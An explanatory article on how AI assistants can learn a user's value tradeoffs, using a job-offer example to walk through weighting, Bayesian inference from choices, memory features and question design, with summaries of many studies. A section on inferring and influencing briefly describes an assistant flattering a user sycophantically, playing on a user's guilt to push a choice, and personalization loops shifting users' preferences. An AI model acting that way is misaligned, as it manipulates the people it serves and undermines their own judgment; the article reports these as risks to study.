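# How AI assistants can learn a user's value tradeoffs without manipulating the user

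## What a value tradeoff is and why an assistant needs to know it

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants have no answer that is right for everyone. For example, whether to take a better-paid job with longer hours depends partly on facts about the job and partly on how much the person cares about money compared with free time. Decision analysts call this kind of comparison a value tradeoff. An assistant that misjudges a user's value tradeoff can get every fact right and still give bad advice.

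In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person prefers.

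### Values, preferences and rates of exchange

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) adopts that definition and separates values from beliefs (what a person takes to be true) and preferences (what a person picks over something else). For example, caring about one's family is a value, thinking that long hours damage a marriage is a belief, and wanting one job rather than another is a preference that may rest on both.

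A value tradeoff is how much of one thing a person cares about they would give up for more of another. A list of someone's values rarely settles a choice without this information, because most people value both money and free time. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, ask how much of one objective a decision maker would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, asks how large a gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another.

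Take a user with two job offers, each for 48 working weeks a year.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Hours a week | 50 | 38 |
| Hours a year | 2,400 | 1,824 |
| Pay per hour | $37.50 | $41.12 |

Choosing B costs the user $15,000 a year and frees 576 hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $26.04, so the offers break even when a free hour is worth about $26 to the user. Someone who would pay more than that for an hour should take B, and someone who would pay less should take A. (Tax would lower the figure, and a real choice would also involve commuting, colleagues and prospects. The example leaves them out.)

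### What a weight means

The standard way to write such a comparison is the additive model:

U = w1·v1 + w2·v2

Here U is the overall value of an offer, v1 is its score for income and v2 is its score for free time. The weights w1 and w2 set how much each score counts. Each further consideration adds a term to the sum. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a common convention in which the worst option on each consideration scores 0 and the best scores 100. Offer A then scores 100 for income and 0 for free time, and offer B scores the reverse.

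The two scales use different units, and Morton describes the weights as the exchange rates between them. More exactly, a weight is the value to the user of moving from the bottom of one scale to the top, as a share of the total for both scales. In the example, w1 is the weight for the step from $75,000 to $90,000, and w2 is the weight for 576 free hours. If a user values an hour at $40, the hours are worth $23,040, compared with $15,000 of income. Then w2 is about 0.61 and w1 about 0.39, so B scores 61 and A scores 39. If a user values an hour at $15, the hours are worth $8,640, so A scores 63 and B scores 37.

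A weight depends on the offers being compared as well as on the user's values, so it doesn't measure how important something is to a person in general. Suppose the first employer raises offer A to $105,000. The user's tradeoff is still $40 an hour, but the step in income is now $30,000. The weight on income therefore rises from 0.39 to 0.57, the break-even rate doubles to about $52, and A becomes the better offer.

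For this reason Morton calls questions of the form "how important is this compared with that?" meaningless, although people answer them readily. The experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* support this view. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range of outcomes on offer, though they should have. So a user who tells an assistant that free time is "very important" has not said how much pay they would give up for more of it. The assistant would learn more by asking about specific amounts. For example, it could describe a job that pays $75,000 for 50 hours a week and ask whether the user would rather raise the pay to $90,000 or cut the week to 38 hours.

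### Why no recommendation is neutral

An assistant that recommends A acts as if an hour of the user's time were worth less than $26, and one that recommends B acts as if it were worth more. This is true even if the word "values" never appears in the answer and the system contains nothing resembling a number for w2.

Rules of thumb also depend on a rate for trading time against money. "Take the higher salary" assumes the 576 hours are worth less than $15,000 to the user. "Take the job that pays more per hour" favours B, but it would also favour a job of one hour a week at $42 over both offers. "Most people in your position would choose A" replaces the user's rate with other people's. An assistant can leave the rate to the user by setting out what they would gain and give up with each offer, without recommending one. If it says which offer is better "on balance", it has assumed a rate. When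 it acts on the user's behalf, for example by accepting overtime shifts, it applies a rate without giving the user a recommendation to argue with.

The assistant only needs to know whether the user values an hour at more or less than $26, not the exact rate. Morton recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying the weights within an interval and checking whether the ranking changes. If what the assistant knows puts the value of an hour between $35 and $60, B is the better recommendation across the whole range, and a more exact figure wouldn't change it. If the range is $20 to $35, the assistant doesn't know which job to recommend, even if it can give fluent reasons for one.

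### Where the model fails

A single rate is an approximation even for people who are happy to trade. In *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time*, Mas and Pallais (2019) studied applicants for real, temporary work-from-home jobs in phone surveys and data entry. Each applicant chose between two versions of the job that differed by five hours a week and in the hourly wage, which the researchers set at random. Among unemployed applicants, an hour of free time was worth more when they had less of it left. Its average value was $4.80 when the choice was between working 5 and 10 hours a week, about $9 between 20 and 25, and almost $22 between 40 and 45.

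The dollar figures don't carry over to the user with two offers, who earns nearly three times the $14 an hour that the researchers predicted for those applicants, but the way an hour's value changes with the number of hours worked probably does. This variation doesn't affect the choice between A and B, which depends only on the average worth of the 576 hours. It becomes a problem when an assistant stores the rate it learned from that choice and applies it a year later to the question of cutting a 38-hour week to 30.

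The additive form is more restrictive because it requires free time to add the same number of points to U whatever the salary. This fails for a house buyer in Morton's example, who values extra space in a cheap house because there is money left over for parties, but not in an expensive house, where it only means more cleaning. The same can happen with free time if the user wants it for travel but can't afford to travel on the lower salary. A different formula sometimes helps. Health economists multiply years of life by a factor for quality of life instead of adding the two, because zero extra years have no value however good the health.

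Some people refuse the exchange altogether. Suppose the user keeps the Sabbath and offer A sometimes requires work on Saturdays. The user may be unwilling to give up Saturdays at any price, and may find the question "how much would it take?" faintly insulting. Psychologists call these protected or sacred values. A model can't capture them with a large weight. If it assigns free Saturdays a value of $50,000 a year, offer A ranks higher once it pays $60,000 more, and the assistant recommends the job the user had ruled out.

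A defender of the model can reply that people who say "no amount" make such exchanges all the time. Parents who call a child's safety priceless still accept the risk of driving the child to swimming lessons. Morton gives a similar example: "which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no proper answer, but how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives does. The reply is strong for public budgets, where somebody must choose and refusing to state an exchange rate only hides the one being used. It is much weaker when an assistant is advising one person, who can consistently turn down every job with Saturday work and accept losing those offers. The assistant does better to treat such a value as a constraint, drop the offers that break it, and weigh income against time among the rest. It still has to find out whether the user means a constraint, because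 "I'd never work weekends" can also be an emphatic way of stating a preference.

Other users have no settled rate. Preferences can be represented by numbers only if they are complete, meaning the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to chocolate also prefers tea to chocolate. Many people facing offers A and B can't say which is better but don't think they are equal either. If offer B then rises by $500, a person who found the offers exactly equal would take B, while a person with no settled rate would still be unable to choose. An assistant that reports a rate of $26 for the second person has made that number up.

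### Inferring, asking and influencing

An assistant can try to learn a user's rate through implicit inference, which means estimating a person's tradeoffs from what they say in passing, choose, edit or accept, without raising the subject. If the user asks for help apologizing to a friend for cancelling a third dinner, and blames work, the assistant may raise its estimate of what an hour is worth to them. Explicit elicitation means asking the user directly, for example, "Would you still take B if it paid $70,000?" A yes implies that an hour is worth about $35 or more to them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of assistants that adapt to individual users, observe that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, so designers frequently turn to implicit ones.

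Evidence of a preference can be stated or revealed. A stated preference is one the person describes, such as "time matters more to me than money". A revealed preference is inferred from the person's choices, such as having twice turned down shorter hours for higher pay. This distinction is separate from whether the assistant asks or infers. The user's remark about the cancelled dinner is a statement, but the assistant still has to infer a rate from it. Mas and Pallais asked their applicants outright, but told them that anyone hired would get the job they had picked, so the answers were real choices. They also gave hypothetical choices to hourly workers in a national survey. The two kinds of evidence produced similar values for time outside work, at 58 percent of the predicted wage in the field experiment and 61 percent in the survey.

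The assistant may save what it learns in user memory, the information about a user that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. If it saves the note "prefers shorter hours" after the user has one bad week in March, that note can affect its advice about a job offer in October.

Knowledge of this kind also gives an assistant more ways to go wrong. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when correction, qualification or an independent view is called for, as when an assistant praises offer A because the user sounds excited about it. A working definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, though other definitions draw the line elsewhere. An assistant that had picked up the user's guilt about a neglected family could play on that guilt to push offer B. Yun and Wang's team had 20 people chat with a bot for a month and then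 judge its reading of their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, and in response the team warned of "weaponized empathy", the use of apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations to measure how often AI undermines users' own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions.

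OpenAI warns against two opposite errors in its new Model Spec, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need help, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. An assistant could try to avoid the second error by asking, but people often construct their preferences as they answer, as Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference*, so a question can create the tradeoff rate it was meant to measure.

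Inference carries a similar risk. Xu and colleagues describe personalization as a closed loop, in which an estimate of the user's preferences shapes what the assistant does and the user's reactions refine the estimate. They expect the loop to bring the assistant closer to the user's preferences, but it could also shift those preferences toward the assistant's estimate, and the user's reactions might look much the same either way. Since asking about a person's value tradeoffs and inferring them may both change those tradeoffs, should an assistant ask, infer, or combine the two?

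## Inferring tradeoffs from conversation, behaviour and memory

Inference takes no extra effort from the user, because the evidence is already in what they say and do. Suppose the user with two job offers had asked an assistant, some months earlier, for help wording a message that turned down five hours of overtime at $30 an hour. That request contained evidence about what an hour of free time is worth to them. To use that evidence when advising on the offers, the assistant has to notice the refusal, interpret it, store the conclusion, retrieve it when the offers come up, and apply it. A mistake at any of these steps can make the advice generic, or personalized but wrong.

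### Noticing the evidence

Evidence of a user's tradeoffs can be a remark ("I never see my kids"), a choice, an edit to a draft or a complaint about an answer. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested how well AI systems pick up such evidence. They took 1,000 preferences and personal constraints of 50 synthetic users and wrote each one into chat histories in three versions. One example is hay fever. In the explicit version, the user mentions getting it every spring. In the incidental version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user talks about watery eyes on windy days with blossom and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness, but never mentions an allergy.

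The researchers then asked each system direct questions, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" Gemini 3.1 Flash, which had the whole history in its context, answered 99.5% of the questions correctly after the explicit version, 80.9% after the inferential one and 56.1% after the incidental one. In the inferential version the whole conversation is about the topic, while in the incidental version the preference is a side detail in a task about something else, like the cancelled dinners in a user's request for help with an apology. Feng and colleagues note that most people use chatbots for tasks such as refining emails or fixing code, so a lot of real evidence is probably incidental.

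Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found a similar decline with RealPref, their collection of 1,300 preferences from 100 synthetic users. They graded free-form answers to questions where a preference should have mattered. Scores were highest when the user had stated the preference directly, and lower when the user had only hinted at it through metaphors or rhetorical questions, or had revealed it gradually over several sessions. The drop was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because the other models made little use of preferences in free-form answers however the user had expressed them. Value tradeoffs are likely to emerge gradually too, since a single refusal of overtime is much weaker evidence than a year of refusals.

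### Interpreting one refusal

The logistic choice model is a standard way to turn a choice into an estimate. It assumes that people usually pick the option that is worth more to them, and that they do so more reliably when the difference is large:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·D))

Here D is how much better off the user is, in dollars, if they decline. The sensitivity s sets how closely the user's choices follow D. When s is zero, the user is equally likely to accept or decline, and when s is very high, they almost always choose the better option.

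A user who declines the overtime gains five free hours and loses $30 for each, so D = 5 × (v − 30), where v is the value of a free hour. Suppose the assistant gives v equal probability of being $15 or $40 and assumes a sensitivity of 0.02 per dollar.

| | Free hour worth $15 | Free hour worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from declining (D) | −$75 | $50 |
| Sensitivity × D | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of declining | 18% | 73% |
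| Probability before the refusal | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after the refusal | 20% | 80% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales so that the results add up to 100%:

P($40 | declined) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.182) ≈ 0.80

The refusal is four times as likely if a free hour is worth $40, so the odds in favour of that value rise from even to 4 to 1. The job offers are equally good if a free hour is worth about $26, so the assistant should now lean towards offer B, which has shorter hours. A second refusal under the same conditions would multiply the odds by four again and raise the probability of the $40 value to 94%.

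These figures depend heavily on the sensitivity, which the assistant assumed. The same refusal raises the probability of $40 to only 58% if the sensitivity is 0.005 per dollar, but to above 99.9% if it is 0.1. The assistant can't tell from one refusal which sensitivity is right.

An assistant built on a language model is more likely to write a note such as "prioritizes free time" than to run this calculation. The note leaves out the 20% chance that the user would rather have the money.

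### Preference or error

The calculation also assumes that the refusal depends only on how much the user values free time. If the user was too ill to work that week, they would have declined at either value, so the probability stays at 50%. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance the user was ill, and that ill users decline 95% of the time, the probability should rise only to about 60%.

A user's dislike of their manager can mislead the assistant even more. Suppose a free hour is worth only $15 to the user, but they would give up $25 an hour to avoid the manager who runs the overtime shifts. After subtracting that $25, an hour of overtime is worth only $5 to them, and declining the overtime leaves them $50 better off. Someone who gets on with the manager and values a free hour at $40 would gain the same amount by declining, so both have a 73% chance of refusing. But they need opposite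 advice about the job offers. The user who dislikes the manager should take offer A, which pays more, as long as they wouldn't be working under that manager.

Now suppose the user likes the manager and values a free hour at $15, but wrongly believes that tax will take $25 of every $30. They again see a $50 gain from declining, and the chance of refusing is still 73%. A helpful assistant would correct this mistake instead of recording a love of free time. Further refusals wouldn't help the assistant tell these users apart, because the manager or the mistaken belief would produce the same choice each time. The assistant would need different evidence, such as a complaint about the manager or a question about tax.

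Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, showed that the problem is general. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes any mistakes the person tends to make. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour. A person who turns down overtime could want free time and plan perfectly, want money but reliably choose whatever brings them less of it, or want nothing in particular and refuse out of habit. Even a record of what the person would do in every possible situation wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each one fits the whole record.

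Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. The absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, "the person wants to do exactly what they do" needs no account of human psychology. The true explanation has to describe real human biases, so it is probably more complicated. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

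People share many such assumptions, for example that nobody enjoys flu and that regret is often a sign of a mistake. A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up most of them, so it is unlikely to conclude that a user wants to be poor. The argument matters more where reasonable people would disagree. Suppose a user accepts every overtime shift and complains about every one. They may want the money and enjoy grumbling, or they may want the time and find it hard to say no. An assistant that picks either reading is assuming which of the user's actions to trust. The complaints help only if the assistant also assumes that people know and report what they want. A later section compares what people say with what they choose.

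### What a month of conversation reveals

Casual conversation can reveal more about a person's values than a single choice. Yun and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from it with their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, which compares an AI's picture of someone's values with the person's own. Their 20 participants sent a chatbot called Day an average of 159 messages over about 24 days. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to chat like a good friend and no mention of values. Participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire by Schwartz that scores 19 values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to be wealthy, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to that person. A language model then used each participant's chats to answer the same 57 items on their behalf.

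The model gave the participant's exact answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would be exactly right 17% of the time and within one point at most half the time, so the model learned something, but not much. Across the 19 values, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

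Even these averages may overstate the model's accuracy. For the value of developing one's own ideas, 74.6% of its answers were within one point, but a measure of agreement that corrects for chance was only 0.01. This can happen when almost everyone rates a value highly, because a model that predicts a high score for everybody will usually be nearly right without knowing how people differ. The highest score on this measure was 0.48, for humility.

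The model also overestimated self-direction, which covers freedom of thought and action, and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this bias from its training data. An assistant with the same bias might overrate a user's wish for an independent career and underrate their wish to live near their parents or keep religious customs. Because it would repeat the error with many users, the error wouldn't average out as random mistakes do.

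The model also did poorly at inferring how much people valued wealth, which matters for anyone weighing income against time. Fewer than half of its answers were within one point of the participant's own, and its ratings of the three wealth items were inconsistent. One participant rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2, partly because he had mentioned having a cheap kebab for lunch.

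The model also treated silence as evidence. Another participant rated living in a secure and stable country a 5, but the model estimated a 2 because the subject had never come up. Few people discuss national security with a chatty companion, whether or not they care about it, so by Bayes' rule silence should hardly change the estimate.

The questionnaire is an imperfect standard. Some participants had misread items, and in a blind comparison 5 of the 20 thought the model's chart of their values represented them better than the chart from their own answers. The questionnaire also measures importance, not tradeoffs, so even correct predictions of every answer wouldn't show whether an hour of free time was worth $15 or $40 to someone. The participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks.

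In another part of the study, a model answered questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them without knowing how the model had produced it. Answers based on the chats scored 77 when converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and answers based only on the 19 questionnaire scores scored 73, even though the questionnaire took about 20 minutes and the chats spanned weeks. The chats also let the model copy a participant's phrasing, so the difference in how well the two sources conveyed values may be even smaller.

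### Values or surface features

A user's past choices often share several features, and the assistant has to work out which mattered. Suppose a user has accepted three contracts, all with short hours and all from small firms. The next decision is between long hours at a small firm and short hours at a large one. If the user cared about the hours, they should choose the large firm, but an assistant that had learned "likes small firms" would recommend the small one.

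Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test on this pattern in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Each of their simulated users consistently preferred AI tools that paired one value with one surface feature. For example, a user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. A model was given 5, 20 or 40 such choices and then had to predict which tool the user would pick when the harmless one was informal and the fair one formal.

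On average, the nine models' predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from chance. Showing more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

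A model that follows the surface feature may be right, since the value and the feature had predicted the earlier choices equally well, and some people do choose a tool for its tone. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. But a model that favoured neither would score about 50%, so 30% shows a clear tilt towards the surface feature. The models did well when the researchers told them which value each option reflected, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value from the choices. The nine models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

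### Learning from edits and corrections

An edit is unusually good evidence of a user's preferences because it shows both what the assistant proposed and what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a method for learning from these edits. The assistant infers a description of the user's preferences from past revisions and uses it for the next piece of writing, aiming to keep the total amount of editing low. In one example, the user turns a paragraph about the origins of farming into bullet points.

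Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can have several explanations and that preferences may depend on the context. A user who adds bullet points may want them always, only for summaries, or only that day. Edits that involve value tradeoffs are just as ambiguous. A user who deletes "I am happy to work weekends" from a cover letter may want to protect their weekends, or may think the sentence sounds desperate.

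*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this ambiguity by averaging follow-up corrections, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", over many conversations. A single correction may reflect the task, a factual error or a change of subject. These causes vary between conversations, while a lasting preference recurs, so the average should reveal it.

UPSHIFT takes this average inside the model, without writing a description of the user. For each past conversation, it records the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it writes) for the first reply (h0) and for a reply after feedback (h1). The difference d = h1 − h0 represents how the correction changed the answer. UPSHIFT averages these differences over a user's conversations to get a vector, v. When the user asks something new, it adds a multiple of v to the activations, which shifts the answer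 in the direction of the user's usual corrections.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users, using topics absent from the earlier conversations. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, from 1364 to 1605. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means winning about 80% of the time. Tests with other users' vectors and with the direction reversed indicated that the gain came from each user's own preferences. The judge was a language model given the user's profile, so the result still needs to be confirmed with real people.

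Averaging separates lasting causes from passing ones, but a lasting cause can be an error rather than a preference. A user with a mistaken belief about tax will push the answers the same way in every conversation. The method also assumes that corrections make users more satisfied with the next answer, but a satisfying answer about a job offer can still be bad advice. For example, someone who always asks for a more encouraging reply would get encouragement without asking.

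### What assistants store

An assistant can use what it infers in later conversations only if the inference enters user memory or the assistant can find the original chat again. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes its replacement, which is built on "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from past chats without waiting for the user to ask. OpenAI introduced the process in 2025 alongside saved notes and built a whole new memory system on it in 2026. The process also updates memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

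In addition to past chats, ChatGPT can draw on files, the user's standing instructions and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave out details. An inference about someone's attitude to work could therefore affect an answer without appearing in the summary.

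Claude also generates memory from a user's chats, by default on individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can also have Claude search earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a memory that users can view and edit by topic, and that Claude shares between ordinary chat and Cowork, where it carries out tasks. Google's Gemini has been able to use past chats since 2025.

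By default, Claude does not store information about subjects that Anthropic considers sensitive, such as health or beliefs, though users can choose to include them. This protects privacy, but it could also remove the explanation for a choice. If a user declines Saturday overtime because of an illness or the Sabbath, the memory might record the refusal without the reason. In a later conversation, Claude could then mistake the refusal for evidence of how much the user values free time.

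Short notes lose information in the same way. "Prefers shorter hours" omits the wage, the date and any doubt about the inference. "Declined five hours of overtime at $30 an hour in March, reason unknown" takes little more space, and if the user later mentions a terrible manager, it lets the assistant reconsider whether the hours were the reason.

### From memory to advice

A stored note affects advice only if the assistant retrieves it at the right moment. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to help. A note about overtime may be relevant to a question about two job offers but share no words with it. Long histories make retrieval harder. When Guo and colleagues lengthened the conversation history from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), models followed preferences less well. At the same total length, scores also fell when more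 of the unrelated conversation came between the preference and the question.

Models can also recall a preference but fail to act on it. For each preference in their test, Feng and colleagues wrote a second task that depended on it without mentioning it, such as planning a spring picnic for the user with hay fever. None of the 16 systems they tested acted on more than about two-thirds of the preferences it could correctly state when asked. The rate was lowest for preferences related to health, where mistakes can do the most damage. Dedicated memory software helped. Mem0, which extracts individual facts from conversations, raised the rate for the small model GPT-4o-mini from 16.3% to 54.6%.

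To find out why the system with Mem0 failed to act on known preferences, the researchers took 722 such cases and gave the model progressively more help. Supplying the original conversation fixed the answer in 30.7% of cases, so retrieval had failed. In another 53.0%, the model acted on the preference only when the researchers stated it outright, which means it had the relevant conversation but didn't draw the right conclusion from it. In the remaining 16.2%, it didn't act on the preference even then.

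Some of this is easy to improve. Guo and colleagues added one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's past preferences. With a history of 142,000 tokens, this helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini about as much as worked examples or a separate search through the history. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026 in OpenAI's internal tests.

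Applying a preference to a new kind of situation is harder. Guo and colleagues included cases where one preference suggests another. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Models did worse on these cases than on the original preferences. An assistant makes the same kind of inference when it uses a user's refusal of overtime to advise them on a job offer. It can also be too confident in that inference, because the value of an hour changes with the number of hours worked.

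These tests mostly cover preferences and constraints that a suitable answer clearly has to respect, such as a peanut allergy. A value tradeoff is a matter of degree, and the assistant may estimate it wrongly. Feng and colleagues passed an answer if it took the preference into account better than an answer written without memory. That works for an allergy the researchers wrote into the history themselves. With a real user, an assistant would pass a similar test by recommending offer B because of its note about overtime, even if the user had only been avoiding a manager.

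## Learning tradeoffs by asking

If an assistant doesn't know whether a user turned down overtime to protect their free time or to avoid a manager, it can ask. It can also ask what an hour of free time is worth to them, although how much it learns depends on the form of the question.

### Forms of question

| Form | Question about the job offers | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like and dislike about each job?" | Considerations and firm limits, but no rate |
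| Rating | "How important is free time to you, from 1 to 10?" | A rough priority, but no rate |
| Choice | "Would you rather earn $90,000 for 50 hours a week or $80,000 for 38?" | An upper or lower limit on the rate |
| Matching | "What salary would make offer B exactly as good as offer A?" | A single figure for the rate |
| Swing weighting | "Imagine a job with the lower salary and the longer week. Would you rather raise the pay to $90,000 or cut the week to 38 hours? If that change is worth 100 points, how many is the other worth?" | Weights for these two offers |

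An open question can bring up things the assistant hadn't considered, such as the Sabbath or a difficult manager. A choice between options is easier to answer but only sets a limit on how much the user values their time. In the table, the shorter week pays $10,000 less and frees 576 hours, so a user who picks it values an hour at about $17 or more. Matching gets a figure from one question, which is what salary would make the shorter week exactly as good as the longer one. If the user answers $68,000, they would give up $22,000 for the 576 hours, or about $38 an hour.

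In swing weighting, the assistant also asks about importance, but unlike in a rating, it asks about specific changes in pay and hours. A user who gives 100 points to the shorter week and 65 to the higher pay has weights of 100/165, or 0.61, for time and 0.39 for income. Someone who values an hour at $40 would have these weights. Matching, choices and swing weighting should therefore all give the same rate, but in practice they often don't.

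People find it hard to state directly how much weight they give each consideration. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, asked people to rank ten features of news articles by importance. The rankings predicted poorly which articles those people chose, and weights estimated from their earlier choices predicted better.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses people's choices between AI responses to estimate how much weight each user gives to qualities such as accuracy. For 16% of users the estimated weight on accuracy was zero, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. The users with a zero weight may not have noticed the errors, so the estimate doesn't prove that they were happy to be misinformed. Averages also hid differences in taste. A user with average tastes would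 choose a response with a table over the same response without one 54% of the time, but 42% of users preferred no table.

### Choosing the next question

Few users will answer twenty questions before they get any advice, so the assistant should ask the most informative ones. The standard method starts with a probability for each possible weight or rate. For every question it could ask, the assistant calculates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty on average. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction, uses the answer to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats.

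The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p·log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and H is in bits. Two equally likely possibilities give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The value of a question is its expected information gain:

Expected information gain = H(now) − average H(after the answer)

The average covers all possible answers, each in proportion to its probability.

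Suppose the assistant again thinks a free hour is equally likely to be worth $15 or $40 to the user. It can ask the user to choose between offer A and a version of offer B with a different salary. The table uses the logistic choice model with a sensitivity of 0.0003 per dollar, which is lower than in the overtime example because a year's pay involves much larger sums.

| Question | Chance of choosing B if an hour is worth $15 | Chance of choosing B if an hour is worth $40 | Expected information gain |
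|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B at $88,000? | 88% | 99.8% | 0.06 bits |
| A, or B at $75,000? | 13% | 92% | 0.52 bits |
| A, or B at $50,000? | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | Under 0.01 bits |

Asking about B at $75,000 sets the price of a free hour at $26, the break-even rate for the real offers. A user who values an hour at $40 will probably pick B, while one who values it at $15 will probably pick A. If the user picks B, the probability that they value an hour at $40 rises from 50% to 88%. If they pick A, it falls to 9%. The assistant would learn little from asking about B at $50,000, which almost everyone would refuse, or at $88,000, which almost everyone would accept.

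A question helps the assistant learn a user's tradeoffs only if users with different tradeoffs tend to answer it differently. For example, the assistant may be unable to predict whether a user would rather have Mondays or Fridays off, but if users who value an hour highly are as likely to say Friday as those who don't, the answer reveals nothing about how much this user values an hour.

The best question for learning the rate may also differ from the best one for choosing a job. Suppose an hour is equally likely to be worth any amount from $20 to $80 to the user, who answers without error. Asking them to choose between A and B at $61,200 tests whether an hour is worth more than $50 to them, so the answer halves the range and gives 1 bit of information about the rate. But if they choose A, there is still a 20% chance that an hour is worth less than $26 to them, which would make A the better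 of the two real offers. Asking about the real offers gives only 0.47 bits about the rate, but it settles which job to recommend.

 

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe a system that picks the survey questions whose answers would likely reveal the most about the other answers it needs to predict. It stops when the remaining questions would likely add too little. They tested it on the recorded answers of American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. With answers to 6% of the questionnaire, the system's predictions improved 94% as much as they did with a person's full set of answers.

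*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to open conversation, where no list of possible weights exists. A language model generates varied guesses about the user, and the system discards any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes questions, and the system estimates each question's information gain from the answers the model predicts under each guess.

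In the game 20 Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting a model to ask informative questions. GPT-4o identified 93% of animals instead of 45%. Its success rate fell to 70% when it chose among the proposed questions by its own judgment, and to 25% when the system kept guesses that conflicted with earlier answers. The method also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users, though by less. Questions about someone's taste in films are less likely to have a clear answer than questions about an animal.

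### Letting a language model write the questions

Earlier systems mostly chose from a fixed pool of examples or questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write new ones in response to each user's answers, a method they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions, open questions, or examples for the user to judge.

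The study had 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes on one subject: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others described their preferences in writing or labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments of new cases. Its predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after written descriptions in all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm the difference for stealing bread.

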